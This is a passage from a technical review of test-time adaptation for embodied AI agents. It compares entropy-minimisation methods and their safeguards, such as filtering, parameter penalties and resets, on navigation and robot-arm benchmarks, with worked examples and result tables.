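Wang and colleagues also tested FSTTA on other agents. On REVERIE's unseen split, GOAT fell from 53.82% to 53.48% and ScaleVLN from 54.25% to 54.15%. (ScaleVLN's score matches the disputed one for DUET by coincidence.) The drops were larger on R2R, where ScaleVLN fell from 81% to 78% and GOAT from 78% to 77%. On GSA-R2R, an extension of R2R with more varied buildings and instructions, no success rate changed by more than one point.

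Running times also suggest that the groups did not run the same computation. Compared with unadapted DUET, FSTTA made an episode on REVERIE take 29% longer in Gao and colleagues' measurements, almost three times as long in Wang and colleagues', and almost seven times as long in Hu and colleagues'. The groups used different graphics cards, but each measured both methods in its own set-up, so the hardware alone is unlikely to explain such different ratios.

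Gao and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply or a correction. The public code may differ from the version that produced their results, so both sets of figures could be accurate. Ko, Hu and Wang and their colleagues were all presenting rival methods, and a weak result for FSTTA made those methods look better. But a re-implementation and the official code both left agents' results on REVERIE almost unchanged, while the gain of 7 points comes from one group's runs. Until another group reproduces the 54.15% figure, it is better treated as unconfirmed than as evidence that refined entropy updates work in navigation.

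### How realistic the tests were

Gao et al., Hu et al. and Wang et al. all used a batch size of 1, as a robot would have to, so each update depended on a single agent's recent experience, with no other episodes to balance it.

The random order is less realistic. A household robot would carry out hundreds of instructions in the same home, but in a shuffled stream the next episode often takes place in a different building. Shuffling prevents an agent from adapting to one home for long, and its updates from drifting for long in the direction that one home's episodes push them. The tests could therefore understate the benefit of adaptation, its harm, or both. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their stream only simulates online use and call for a dataset closer to practical conditions.

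Averaging over several orders makes the results depend less on any one sequence, but it can hide a collapse in one run out of five. The tables from Gao and colleagues and from Wang and colleagues give averages without the spread between runs, so they don't show how often a deployed agent would do much worse than the average.

### Measured harm and unmeasured confidence

The clearest harm from Tent is HAMT's loss of 2.39 points on the unseen validation split and 6.67 on the test split. DUET took less efficient routes when updated at every step and did worse on the combined stream, though both results come from a single group. Success changed by one point or less for GOAT on REVERIE and for the agents tested on R2R and R2R-CE in unseen buildings. No published run shows a navigation agent collapsing to the near-zero accuracy that Tent reached in long tests on images, but those tests used millions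 of inputs, while the navigation streams had a few thousand episodes.

Success rate, SPL and path length don't measure confident errors, because they depend only on where the agent went. An update that made every wrong choice more confident without changing the order of the options would leave all three unchanged. DUET fails in about 53% of unseen validation episodes with or without Tent, but with Tent it could be making the same mistakes with much more confidence. A drop in the success rate shows that some of the agent's choices changed. Sharpening a single prediction cannot change the agent's choice, so at least part of the harm must have come from the effect of one update on other predictions.

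A direct measurement would need the distance to the goal at every point, which the simulator already provides. Wang and colleagues use this distance to judge whether a move brought the agent closer. Researchers could record a set of views from the unadapted agent's episodes, mark the moves that led away from the goal, and compare the probability the agent gives those moves before and after adaptation. Using the same views each time would keep changes in the agent's route from affecting the comparison.

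## Filtering, constraining and resetting the updates

Engineers have tried to make entropy minimisation safer without giving the model outside information, by leaving some predictions out of the update, limiting how far the update can move the model, or undoing the changes after a while. Most of these remedies come from image classification, where their main purpose is to prevent collapse. They may not be enough for an agent that was already heading confidently for the wrong room before the first update.

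### Leaving out uncertain predictions

EATA, a method from 2022, updates the model on a prediction only if its entropy H is low enough. As Press and colleagues set out the rule, the threshold for K possible options is

H₀ = 0.4 log K.

EATA skips predictions whose entropy H is above the threshold H₀ and multiplies the loss of the others by exp(H₀ − H), so the most confident predictions count most. With 1,000 image classes the threshold is 2.76, so a prediction that splits the probability equally between 15 breeds of dog passes, with an entropy of 2.71. With four possible moves the threshold is 0.55. If the three other moves share the remaining probability equally, the leading move needs a probability of at least 0.86 to pass.

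EATA also skips predictions that are too similar to the average of all earlier ones, so that repeated answers don't dominate the updates. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical sets of probabilities and 0 for those with no overlap, and on ImageNet it skips predictions above 0.05. This limit can't work for an agent. If four moves have been equally likely on average, the similarity is never below 0.5, so EATA would skip every step. The average would also tell us little, because "move 2" is a different door at each junction.

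Niu and colleagues included an entropy filter in their 2023 method, SAR, for a different reason. As a network collapsed, they saw its gradients suddenly grow large and then shrink almost to zero. They wanted to exclude the images that produced the large gradients, but normal gradient size varies between networks and kinds of corruption, so no single gradient threshold would suit them all. They filtered by entropy instead, because it always lies between 0 and log K. This removed some of the harmful images, but others had low entropy despite their large gradients and still passed.

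### A wrong move at 95% confidence

Suppose an agent on a landing has four possible moves. It gives the living-room door a probability of 0.95 and divides the rest equally among the balcony door, which is the right one, and two other moves. The entropy is 0.25, below the threshold of 0.55, so EATA's entropy filter accepts the prediction and gives it a weight of 1.35. One step of size 1 on the logits then raises the probability of the living-room door from 0.950 to 0.964. That door was 57 times as likely as the balcony door before the step and is about 81 times as likely after it.

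If the agent had instead favoured the correct move, with a probability of 0.70 on the balcony door and 0.10 on each of the other moves, the entropy would be 0.94. The filter would discard this correct but less confident prediction while keeping the confident error.

DUET's confident errors on REVERIE showed that a stricter threshold would not help, because it would also exclude correct moves made with the same confidence. Filtering can still be worthwhile if confident predictions are right more often than uncertain ones, because a smaller share of the updates then comes from errors. The benefit depends on how much more accurate the confident predictions are, and they can be less accurate than the uncertain ones.

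### Checking what a prediction depends on

*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) found such a reversal on Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs in which the background can mislead the classifier. The study divided the images into four groups by type of bird and background. In the group with the worst accuracy, accuracy was lowest for the quarter of images with the lowest entropy. Heat maps showed that the network relied mainly on the bird when confidently right and more on the background when confidently wrong. Existing entropy-based methods were less accurate on this group than the unadapted model.

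The study's own method, DeYO ("Destroy Your Object"), therefore adds a check. It damages the shape of the object, for example by cutting the image into patches and shuffling them, and measures how far the probability of the predicted class falls:

drop = p(predicted class, original image) − p(predicted class, damaged image).

If shuffling lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.95 to 0.30, the large drop suggests that the prediction depended on the bird's shape. If the probability falls only to 0.90, the prediction probably depended on the water in the background. DeYO updates on predictions that combine low entropy with a large drop. It did better than the unadapted model on the worst group in Waterbirds. On a test using digits whose colours mislead the classifier, it was the only method whose worst-group accuracy exceeded the 50% expected from guessing.

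DeYO's check removes errors that come from relying on the background. It can miss errors in which the agent recognises the living-room door correctly but has misunderstood the instruction. Shuffling the image would destroy the door's shape and cut the probability of the wrong move from 0.95 to, say, 0.40. Because of this 0.55 drop, DeYO would accept the prediction and strengthen the wrong move.

### Limiting how far the parameters move

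EATA combines its filter with a penalty on changing important parameters. It adds to the loss

β Σᵢ ωᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ⁰)²,

where θᵢ is the current value of parameter i, θᵢ⁰ is its original value, and ωᵢ measures how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. In the ImageNet settings that Chen and colleagues report in *ZeroSiam*, β is 2,000, and EATA estimates the ωᵢ from 2,000 images like those used in training. For an agent, a manufacturer could collect such images before release. The penalty slows the drift away from the original model but does nothing about the original model's mistakes. If the agent left the factory with a probability of 0.95 on the wrong door, staying close to θ⁰ preserves that preference.

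CoTTA, also from 2022, uses two copies of the network, a student and a teacher. The student learns to match the teacher's predictions on altered versions of the input, and the teacher's parameters are a running average of the student's. One bad update therefore changes the teacher only slightly, though a repeated error will gradually affect it. CoTTA also resets a random 0.1% of the weights to their original values at every update. Each weight is reset once every 1,000 updates on average, but after 1,000 updates about 37% of the weights will not have been reset at all.

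SAR looks for a region of parameter values in which entropy changes little, so that a noisy update does less damage. It minimises the worst entropy within a small distance ρ of the current parameters Θ:

minimise over Θ the maximum of H(x; Θ + ε) for ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ.

In practice, SAR makes two gradient calculations for each update:

1. It computes the entropy gradient g at the current parameters.
2. It moves temporarily to Θ + ρ · g/‖g‖, the nearby point where entropy should be highest.
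3. It computes the gradient there, returns to Θ and applies that second gradient.

In Chen and colleagues' timings, SAR took 382 seconds to process 50,000 images, against 193 seconds for Tent. SAR's temporary change to the weights slightly lowers the agent's confidence in the wrong door, but the second gradient still favours that door unless another door has become more probable. Being in a flat region does not rule out collapse either, because a collapsed model also has almost no gradient.

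SAR's effect depends heavily on the network. The 2026 study *CAMA* tested SAR on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. SAR raised accuracy from 61.2% to 67.4% with one version of CLIP, but lowered it from 64.2% to 11.9%, little better than guessing among ten classes, with another version built on a convolutional network. The study did not retune any method for each network, so a lower learning rate might have avoided the failure. However, a deployed agent would have no labels to use in finding that rate.

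### Returning to the original model

RDumb, from 2023, restores the original parameters after every 1,000 updates. It otherwise uses the same filter and loss as ETA, which is EATA without the penalty. Press and colleagues chose the interval using labelled images with kinds of corruption that did not appear in the main tests. They compared RDumb with eight other methods on the older test and the long tests described earlier. A long run has about 117,000 updates, so it includes about 117 resets. The table repeats the ResNet-50 accuracies for no adaptation and ETA, and adds those for three other methods.

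| Method | Older test | Long, easy | Long, medium | Long, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0% | 34.1% | 17.3% | 1.5% |
| ETA (filter only) | 43.8% | 41.4% | 1.1% | 0.2% |
| EATA (filter and penalty) | 41.8% | 48.2% | 35.4% | 8.7% |
| CoTTA | 34.0% | 14.9% | 7.7% | 1.1% |
| RDumb (filter and reset) | 46.5% | 49.3% | 38.9% | 9.6% |

ETA, EATA and RDumb use the same filter, but EATA adds a penalty and RDumb adds a reset, so comparing them shows what each addition contributes. On the medium test, ETA collapsed, and adding either the penalty or the reset prevented this. On the older test, where ETA did not collapse, the penalty lowered the score by 2 points. CoTTA appeared safe on the older test but scored below the unadapted model on all three long tests. It restores each weight about as often as RDumb does, but RDumb restores all the weights at once, so no altered weights remain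 to pull the network back towards its errors. That may explain the difference between them, though the experiment did not isolate this factor.

RDumb had the highest accuracy of all nine methods on these four tests and on a fifth with other corruptions. Press and colleagues also compared it with EATA on nine networks, and EATA was better on two of them, by at most 0.4 points. On a vision transformer, EATA's accuracy was 38.5%, below the unadapted model's 42.0%, while RDumb's was 50.2%.

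A reset removes errors the model has picked up from its updates but leaves its original errors in place. On the hard test, RDumb was still wrong on more than 90% of the images.

SAR keeps a running average of the entropy and restores the original parameters only when that average falls below a small threshold, because a collapsed model has very low entropy. This preserves useful adaptation for longer than resetting on a fixed schedule would. But the average could also fall below the threshold when an agent is rightly certain all the way down a long corridor, while a few confident errors among many hesitant moves would not lower it enough to trigger a reset.

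### What an agent loses when it resets

A reset undoes parameter errors but not position errors, so an agent that went to the living room by mistake is still there afterwards, with the same map and history. Along with the errors, a reset also removes useful changes, such as adjustments to dim lamps or to an owner who calls the study "the den".

Suppose adaptation steadily raises an agent's success rate from 47% to 55% over 100 episodes, after which it would stay there. An agent that resets every 100 episodes would average about 51%, half the possible gain. Resetting after every episode would be safer still, but the agent could never build on earlier episodes. Niu and colleagues make the same objection to methods that restore an image classifier after each input or batch.

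The right interval between resets is also hard to know in advance. RDumb resets after 1,000 updates, which correspond to 64,000 images. An agent that updates once per episode and receives ten instructions a day would take 100 days to reach that point, and it could do a lot of harm in that time. The image test also favours resets, because its corruptions keep changing and old adjustments soon lose their value. A home stays much the same from week to week, so a reset there would discard adjustments that were still useful. FSTTA already comes close to resetting much more often, since the published equations for its slow phase undo nearly all of the fast updates every four episodes.

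### Changing the objective

Methods from 2025 and 2026 try to make the update less likely to end in collapse. Chen and colleagues describe COME (2025) as reserving part of each prediction for uncertainty. If the reserved share were 0.2, an agent choosing between doors could assign a probability of at most 0.8 to any one door, but it could still assign that 0.8 to the wrong one.

Chen and colleagues' own method, ZeroSiam, gives the network two branches. The main branch classifies an image's features as usual and supplies the answer. The side branch first passes the same features through one small extra layer. Write m for the main branch's probabilities and s for the side branch's. The loss is

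L = H(s) + KL(s‖m) + KL(m‖s),

where KL is a measure of the difference between two distributions and equals zero when they are the same. The gradient treats m as fixed, so the updates pull the side branch towards the main one and never the reverse.

Suppose the main branch gives two doors probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40. The loss is 0.67 if the side branch gives the same probabilities, falls to a minimum of 0.65 when it gives the leading door 0.69, and rises to 0.86 when it gives that door 0.90. Plain entropy would keep falling as that probability rose to 1. Chen and colleagues argue that the small layer quickly learns the easiest ways to gain confidence, such as favouring one class, and the KL terms then penalise it for departing from the main branch. Much of the benefit came from simply having two different branches. With a vision transformer on images sorted by class, Tent's accuracy was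 47.3%. Adding a fixed random layer raised it to 60.7%, and a trained layer raised it to 64.1%.

The loss formula alone does not rule out collapse, because the loss would be zero if both branches gave the same certain answer to every image. Chen and colleagues prove that the entropy stays above a positive minimum, but the proof assumes that the main branch has not collapsed. It also requires the KL terms to have a weight above 1, whereas the experiments used exactly 1. The support for ZeroSiam is therefore experimental rather than theoretical.

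The table gives average accuracy over five networks on severely corrupted ImageNet photographs. In the first test, the images arrive sorted by class, somewhat like the similar views an agent sees in a row. The second test mixes 15 kinds of corruption. The COME results use DeYO's filter, because Chen and colleagues built their version on DeYO.

| Method | Sorted by class | Mixed corruptions |
|---|---|---|
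| No adaptation | 29.0% | 29.9% |
| Tent | 30.9% | 14.3% |
| SAR | 38.8% | 39.5% |
| EATA | 40.7% | 42.9% |
| DeYO | 43.1% | 38.1% |
| COME | 42.5% | 34.4% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.9% | 44.2% |

Some failures don't show in the averages. In the sorted test, DeYO's accuracy on noisy images with a small vision transformer fell from 1.8% before adaptation to 0.1%, while ZeroSiam's was 26.5%. When the models adapted to one image at a time, as an agent would, ZeroSiam averaged 52.5% and DeYO 44.0%. The averages for Tent and SAR in that test are unreliable because their scores for one network are identical to the unadapted scores of two others, which looks like a copying error.

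ZeroSiam also ran with learning rates at least ten times as high as Tent's, but this does not explain its whole advantage, because it beat Tent on the sorted images by 11.3 to 28.2 points across a range of learning rates for the main network. The developers took these measurements themselves, on images and on mathematics problems for a language model, and did not test an agent that moves.

### CAMA's guarantee against collapse

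CAMA's loss includes a term for the whole batch as well as for each prediction. It is

L = average entropy + λ · KL(p̄‖π),

where p̄ is the average prediction over the batch, π is a reference for how often each class should occur, and λ sets the strength of the second term. If the model labels nearly every image "kitchen", p̄ moves far from π and the loss rises.

CAMA estimates π from the first few batches, before any update. It uses only the model's ranking of the classes for each image, because exaggerated confidence does not affect the ranking. It also flattens the estimate heavily, so that with ten or more classes, the most common class is at most about 1.17 times as likely as the rarest. In tests, this reference gave almost the same accuracy as the true class frequencies. But the CIFAR test sets contain equal numbers of each class, so a nearly flat reference was bound to do well there.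 The correct actions for an agent that mostly has to go straight ahead would be much less balanced.

The guarantee covers the worst case, in which every image in the batch receives the same prediction p. If λ is greater than 1 and π gives every class some probability, CAMA proves that the loss has a single lowest point, at which the probability of class k is proportional to

πₖ^(λ/(λ−1)).

Every class keeps some probability at the point of lowest loss. Suppose there are two classes, π is 0.6 and 0.4, and λ is 2. The lowest loss is 0.65, at probabilities of 0.69 and 0.31, while giving all the probability to the first class produces a loss of 1.02. With entropy alone, that one-class answer would have a loss of zero. A further proof shows that batches whose predictions differ enough have a lower loss than any collapsed batch.

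The theorem describes where the loss is lowest but does not prove that gradient descent gets there. Its guarantee also weakens as λ approaches 1. CAMA sets λ automatically and reduces it when a batch is small compared with the number of classes. On noisy ImageNet photographs, λ was between 1.00 and 1.01. At 1.01 the exponent is 101, so the small remaining differences in π could make one class hundreds of thousands of times as likely as another. Every class would still have a nonzero probability, as the theorem guarantees, but the prediction could be very close to collapse.

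The guarantee does not suit an agent that adapts to one view at a time. The average over a batch of one is the prediction itself, so the loss pulls every prediction towards the same distribution, whatever the camera shows. *CAMA* acknowledges that streams with strongly related consecutive inputs need a small memory of earlier ones. But an agent also has no fixed list of classes, a problem that DSBR shares and that a memory would not solve.

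In the study's image tests, CAMA had the best accuracy in 20 of 21 combinations of network and benchmark, and it prevented every collapse seen with Tent.

### Preventing collapse and correcting errors

A model can avoid collapse and still mislabel every input. Suppose a batch contains one kitchen and one living room, and π is 0.5 for each. If the model labels both correctly with 0.95 confidence, the average entropy is 0.20, p̄ equals π, and CAMA's loss is 0.20. If it swaps the two labels with the same confidence, the loss is still 0.20.

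CAMA's results contain a milder version of this case. On the CIFAR-10 corruptions where Tent collapsed with one ResNet version of CLIP, Tent assigned 95.8% of the images to a single class. CAMA reduced the largest class's share to 11.1%, close to the true 10%. Accuracy rose from 12.1% to 58.3%, so more than 40% of the predictions were still wrong, although the predictions overall were almost evenly balanced across the classes.

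The study also includes results for CAMA with only the term that aligns p̄ with its target, without the pressure to make individual predictions confident. The table shows accuracy with one version of CLIP.

| Corrupted images | No adaptation | Alignment only | Full CAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 61.2% | 65.4% | 79.5% |
| CIFAR-100-C | 35.8% | 33.1% | 48.8% |
| ImageNet-C | 24.5% | 16.4% | 34.9% |

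On two of the three benchmarks, balancing the predictions without sharpening them was worse than not adapting the model. Entropy minimisation evidently helped once the balancing term kept the predictions from collapsing.

Chen and colleagues tested more directly whether a protected update can correct errors. They adapted each model only to images it had initially misclassified, one at a time, and then measured its accuracy on the full set. The figures are averages over the same five networks.

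| Method | Accuracy after adapting to initial errors |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 29.0% |
| Tent | 21.7% |
| DeYO | 29.8% |
| EATA | 33.5% |
| COME | 33.6% |
| SAR | 33.8% |
| ZeroSiam | 52.0% |

DeYO lowered accuracy in 12 of the 20 combinations of network and corruption type, as we would expect from the 95% example if confident errors can pass its filter. ZeroSiam raised average accuracy by 23 points, so on average at least 23 in every 100 images changed from wrong to right, although the model never received a correct label.

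The corrections must have come through the shared parameters, as in *The Entropy Enigma*, where Tent's early updates on misclassified images partly reversed a shift common to many images. ZeroSiam appears to preserve this effect in conditions where Tent often collapses.

An agent could benefit in the same way if its errors had a common cause, such as a camera mounted lower than the one used in training. Researchers could test this in a simulator by adapting an agent only on episodes it had failed and then running it on all episodes. But if the agent misunderstands a single instruction, such as by taking "the room past the lantern" to mean the living room, adjusting its features to other doorways gives it no information about which room the speaker meant.

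## Signals an agent can obtain without a person

A deployed agent can learn from signals other than its own confidence. It can compare its current features with those from training, or look at what is behind a door it has just chosen. A robot arm can also read its position from its sensors. The value of each signal depends on how well it indicates the right action and whether it is wrong in the same cases as the model it is meant to correct.

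### Matching features to the training data

Hu and colleagues developed IDEA, a navigation method whose signal is the distance between the agent's current features and typical features from training. IDEA learns a prompt and leaves the policy's parameters unchanged. The prompt consists of four vectors that enter the network alongside the image features and change how the network processes them.

Four layers of the network combine the images with the instruction. For each layer ℓ, IDEA stores the mean μ_S and standard deviation σ_S of the features from 128 training routes. In use, it computes the same statistics over the places the agent could go next, with the prompt P inserted. The distance is

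D(P) = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ (‖μ_S − μ(P)‖ + ‖σ_S − σ(P)‖),

where the weight α_ℓ is larger for layers whose features have more influence on the agent's action probabilities.

IDEA also keeps a library of up to 32 earlier prompts. At each step it works as follows:

1. It records the feature statistics of the current place without a prompt.
2. It mixes the stored prompts, giving more weight to those from places with similar statistics.
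3. If the mixture cuts the distance from the training statistics to less than 70% of its value without a prompt, the agent uses the mixture.
4. Otherwise IDEA improves the mixture with 50 gradient steps on D(P) and stores the result. If the library is full, it averages the new entry with the most similar old one.

(The published pseudocode appears to swap the two distances in step 3, which would make the agent use the mixture only when it increased the distance.)

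Entropy still matters in step 2. IDEA stores each prompt with the entropy of the agent's prediction under it, and treats low entropy as a sign of reliability. Write wⱼ for the weight of prompt j, uⱼ for its entropy, A for the table of stored statistics and b for the current ones. IDEA chooses weights that sum to 1 and minimise

‖Aw − b‖² + 0.4 Σⱼ uⱼwⱼ².

If two prompts come from places with identical statistics and have entropies of 0.2 and 0.8, the formula gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The low-entropy prompt dominates even if it made the agent confident in the wrong door. Hu and colleagues prove a limit on the mixture's error in new buildings, but the proof assumes that a prompt's entropy is never smaller than its expected squared error, and a confident error violates that assumption. Even so, the penalty on high entropy improved results on average in their tests.

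A misleading prompt can affect later episodes in places that look similar, including in other buildings. The distance is also a poor guide to which way the agent should go. It can be small in a living room that resembles those in training, even when the instruction leads to the balcony.

An ablation with DUET in REVERIE's unseen validation buildings shows how much the gain depends on the details. The unadapted success rate is 46.98%.

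| Weights of the layers | Nearest stored prompt | Mixture of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard weights | 47.65% | 47.88% |
| Weights by influence on the policy | 50.47% | 56.92% |

Matching features with standard weights added less than one point. The large gain appeared only when IDEA both focused on the layers that affect the agent's choices and mixed the prompts. Stored prompts alone helped little. DUET's success rate on the test split rose from 52.51% to 53.44% when it used a prompt library from both validation splits with no further learning.

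### Judging a move by the next view

IDEA does not check whether a move worked out. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Credit-Guided Policy Improvement for Test-Time Adaptive Vision-Language Navigation*, use the view that follows each move to give that move a positive or negative credit. Their method, CGPI, keeps the original policy frozen and trains a small network, the reranker, that adjusts its logits:

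1. Before a move, CGPI estimates from the current view how favourable each possible move is. It uses four scores, which Li and colleagues call goal, progress, grounding and risk.
2. It averages these estimates, weighted by the frozen policy's probabilities, to get an expected score.
3. After the move, it computes the scores again using the new view. The credit is the observed score minus the expected one, averaged over the four scores.
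4. If the credit is large enough, CGPI takes one gradient step on the reranker. A positive credit makes the chosen move more likely, and a negative credit makes it less likely.
5. CGPI tests the changed reranker on a memory of earlier moves and their credits. It keeps the change if the reranker now agrees better with those credits and the policy is still close to the frozen one. Otherwise it restores the previous reranker.

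Suppose the frozen policy gives the living-room door a probability of 0.70 and the balcony door 0.30. From the landing, the scores are −1 for the living room and +1 for the balcony, so the expected score is −0.4. The agent enters the living room, and the new view gets a score of −0.6. The credit is −0.2, so the update makes the living-room door less likely, whereas entropy minimisation would have made it more likely.

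The reranker can change each logit by at most a fixed amount α. This limits the damage from wrong credits, but it also limits how strong a preference CGPI can reverse. If the policy assigns two doors probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, CGPI can change the choice only if α exceeds 1.47, however much it learns. Li and colleagues do not give the value of α.

### Results for IDEA and CGPI

The table shows percentage success rates in unseen buildings. The IDEA and CGPI figures come from their own developers, who used the same base agents.

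| Agent and benchmark | No adaptation | IDEA | CGPI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAMT, REVERIE validation | 32.95 | 34.92 | 36.97 |
| HAMT, REVERIE test | 30.40 | 32.81 | 34.73 |
| DUET, REVERIE validation | 46.98 | 56.92 | 58.76 |
| DUET, REVERIE test | 52.51 | 55.12 | 57.31 |
| DUET, R2R | 72 | 76 | 79 |
| BEVBert, R2R | 75 | 76 | 79 |
| BEVBert, R2R-CE | 59 | 62 | 65 |
| ETPNav, R2R-CE | 57 | 59 | 61 |

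Both methods improved every agent, including HAMT, which Tent had harmed. The unusually large gains of about 10 and 12 points are for DUET on REVERIE's validation split, where FSTTA's disputed gain also occurred. Hu and colleagues used this split to choose IDEA's prompt length, library size and thresholds, so the result probably overstates IDEA's benefit. The test gains of 2.6 and 4.8 points are more reliable. Neither group reports how much results varied between runs, and no independent group has published a replication.

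CGPI's updates help within the episodes that produce them, as well as over many episodes. When Li and colleagues reset the reranker and its memory before every episode, HAMT's success rate on the REVERIE test split was 32.62%, about halfway between 30.40% without adaptation and 34.73% with the full method.

Li and colleagues also ran CGPI on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, with a policy trained only in simulation. They show three successful routes but give no success rate, so the trial demonstrates that the method can run on a robot, but not how reliable it is.

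### How independent the credit is

CGPI's credit depends partly on the frozen policy's probabilities, which set the expected score. In the example above, if the policy had given the living-room door 0.95 instead of 0.70, the expected score would have been −0.9 instead of −0.4. The same poor view, at −0.6, would then count as better than expected and receive a credit of +0.3, so the update would strengthen the wrong move. A confident error can thus lower the expected score it is compared with. Because the policy is frozen, however, the expected score does not fall further as the reranker learns.

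Li and colleagues ran an ablation with DUET on REVERIE's unseen validation split to measure how much the new view contributes. They varied the signal that drives the updates and compared it with the agent's true progress towards the goal, which the simulator provides.

| Signal for the update | Success rate | Correlation with progress | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score before the move | 54.32% | 0.297 | 31.2% |
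| Score after the move | 56.14% | 0.414 | 24.4% |
| Score before the move, minus expected score | 56.82% | 0.463 | 22.1% |
| Score after the move, minus expected score (CGPI) | 58.76% | 0.572 | 15.4% |

Of the 11.78 points that CGPI gained in this test, 9.84 came from the third signal, which scores the current options in a different way and contains nothing about the outcome of the move. The other 1.94 came from adding the new view, which shows what happened after the move.

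CGPI's four scores may share the policy's mistakes, depending on how CGPI computes them, but Li and colleagues give no formulas. If the scores use the same features as the policy, both could wrongly match "the room past the lantern" to the living room. A sofa would then raise the score, and the wrong turn would receive positive credit.

The check in step 5 would not necessarily catch this error, because the earlier credits come from the same scores. It can reject an update that conflicts with those credits, but a consistent misreading would produce no conflict. The check is still useful against isolated errors. It raised the share of updates kept by CGPI that improved the agent's progress over the next few moves from 54.8% to 74.1%, and the success rate from 57.41% to 58.76%.

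The 15.4% share of updates that pointed the wrong way is an average over all updates. A more relevant test for confident errors would measure that share only at steps where the frozen policy gave a wrong move a high probability. This could be calculated from the simulator data, but Li and colleagues do not report it.

### Why a robot arm may have no usable entropy

Many robot arms now run on vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn images and an instruction into movements. Some choose from a list of discrete action codes, so an engineer can compute the entropy of that choice, as with a navigation agent. Others generate continuous movements by flow matching, which starts with random numbers and repeatedly adjusts them in directions that a network predicts, until they form a plan of movement. These models output one sampled plan without listing the alternatives or their probabilities.

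In principle, an engineer can recover the probability density of a generated movement a from that of its starting noise a₀:

log p(a) = log p₀(a₀) − ∫ div v ds.

The variable v is the predicted direction of adjustment, and s runs from noise to movement. The divergence, div v, is the sum of the rates at which each component of v changes with its own coordinate. SmolVLA, a small VLA model, produces 50 time steps of 32 numbers, so the sum has 1,600 terms at every stage of generation. Estimating the entropy also requires averaging over many generated movements. Random approximations reduce the computation, but the estimate still takes more than the sum over four doors.

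The entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on its units. If a gripper's position is equally likely to be anywhere in a one-centimetre range, the entropy is 0 when the position is measured in centimetres and 2.3 when it is measured in millimetres. A fixed threshold such as 0.4 log K therefore has no direct equivalent for continuous quantities.

### Learning from the arm's own position

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TTT-VLA*, avoid entropy by giving the model a second task whose answer the robot can measure. During training, one part of the network learns to predict the gripper's position and how far it is open from the camera image, the instruction and a learned prompt. The part that generates movements uses the same prompt. In use, the robot's sensors supply the true position, and gradient descent changes only the prompt to reduce the prediction error.

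Zhang and colleagues let the robot attempt the tasks with the original prompt and recorded both failures and successes. They then optimised the prompt on this data for 500 or 1,000 steps and tested it without further updates. The tests used SimplerEnv, which simulates two real robots, the WidowX arm and the Google Robot. Tasks included putting a carrot on a plate, stacking blocks and opening a drawer. The recorded data came from about 800 attempts for WidowX, about 800 for the Google Robot in scenes matched to the real ones, and about 2,000 for the Google Robot in more varied scenes. The middle column of the table shows the effect of adding the position task during training, before any adaptation.

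| Test | Base model | With position task | With adapted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX | 51.1% | 63.5% | 67.4% |
| Google Robot, matched scenes | 67.5% | 68.9% | 72.4% |
| Google Robot, varied scenes | 58.1% | 58.6% | 60.1% |
| WidowX, after training on nine robots | 22.8% | 28.5% | 31.6% |

Adaptation at test time added between 1.5 and 3.9 points. On WidowX, the change in training added roughly three times as much as adaptation did. The WidowX tasks have only 24 starting arrangements, so the recorded attempts probably covered the ones used in the test.

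Zhang and colleagues also paired 800 WidowX episodes from before and after adaptation. After adaptation, 145 episodes changed from failure to success and 114 from success to failure, a net gain of 31 successes. If each of these 259 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the typical net change would be about 16, so the gain is suggestive but not conclusive. Random noise in generating the movements could also have caused some of the changes in both directions.

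When adaptation helped, it often corrected one decision. In one episode, the arm had grasped the carrot but kept pushing down against the table. With the adapted prompt, it approached the carrot in almost the same way and then lifted it.

The position signal is accurate, but it describes where the gripper is, not whether it should be there. An arm that reaches for the spoon when told to pick up the carrot can predict its own position perfectly. Accurate labels also did not guarantee stable learning. When Zhang and colleagues updated the prompt after every sample, at a hundredth of the usual learning rate, performance fell sharply, and they report that such updates sometimes made the prompt collapse. They ran no trials on a real robot.

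### Learning from movements that a checker prefers

*Verify, Act, Distill* (Hiratsuka, Yamamori and Morimoto, 2026) adds a checker that scores movements before the robot makes them. The checker learned from demonstrations and successful attempts to prefer movements close to the recorded ones. This adds information from past successes, but the checker may undervalue a good movement that looks unusual. It also processes images with a more fully trained version of the robot's own model, so both could misinterpret a scene in the same way.

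During adaptation, SmolVLA generates eight candidate plans at a time. The checker scores them, and the robot executes the first ten time steps of their weighted average. A plan that scores one standard deviation above another gets 28 times the weight. After ten episodes of a task, the system keeps only the successful ones and trains a small set of added parameters to reproduce their averaged plans. The robot can then work from a single plan without the checker.

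Hiratsuka and colleagues tested this on 40 tasks from LIBERO, a set of simulated robot arm tasks, with 50 test episodes per task. They used a deliberately undertrained version of SmolVLA. The table gives average success rates when the robot generates one plan at a time after adaptation.

| What the model learned from | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No adaptation | 54.1% |
| Its own plans, successful episodes only | 63.7% |
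| Averaged plans, all episodes | 64.4% |
| Averaged plans, successful episodes only | 70.6% |

The success label and the checker each added about 10 points alone, and 16.5 together. Running the checker on eight plans gave a success rate of 76.4% without learning and 82.3% after it. For a better-trained version of SmolVLA, learning raised the single-plan success rate by only 3 points, from 83.2% to 86.2%.

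The success label mattered more under distribution shift. On LIBERO-plus, which alters the original tasks, adaptation raised the better-trained model's success rate from 20.7% to 24.5% on a subset of 140 tasks. Without the success filter, the average gain was only 0.7 points, with a standard error of 1.1. In 66 of the tasks, all ten attempts failed, so the model had no successful attempts to learn from.

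All the tests were in simulation, and the simulator supplied the success labels. A real robot would need a detector or a person to judge each episode, and Hiratsuka and colleagues warn that the detector's errors would pass directly into the training data. Each successful episode contributed about 15 decisions, so one failure mislabelled as a success could train the model on about 15 decisions from a failed attempt. The system has no check that would undo a bad update, and 5 of the 40 LIBERO tasks got worse. Each task has separate parameters, which prevents the damage from spreading to other tasks.

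The label also arrives only at the end. If the arm drops the carrot, picks it up and finishes, the model also learns from the plan that dropped it. *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) is another proposal for learning when feedback comes late.

### Using entropy to decide when to think longer

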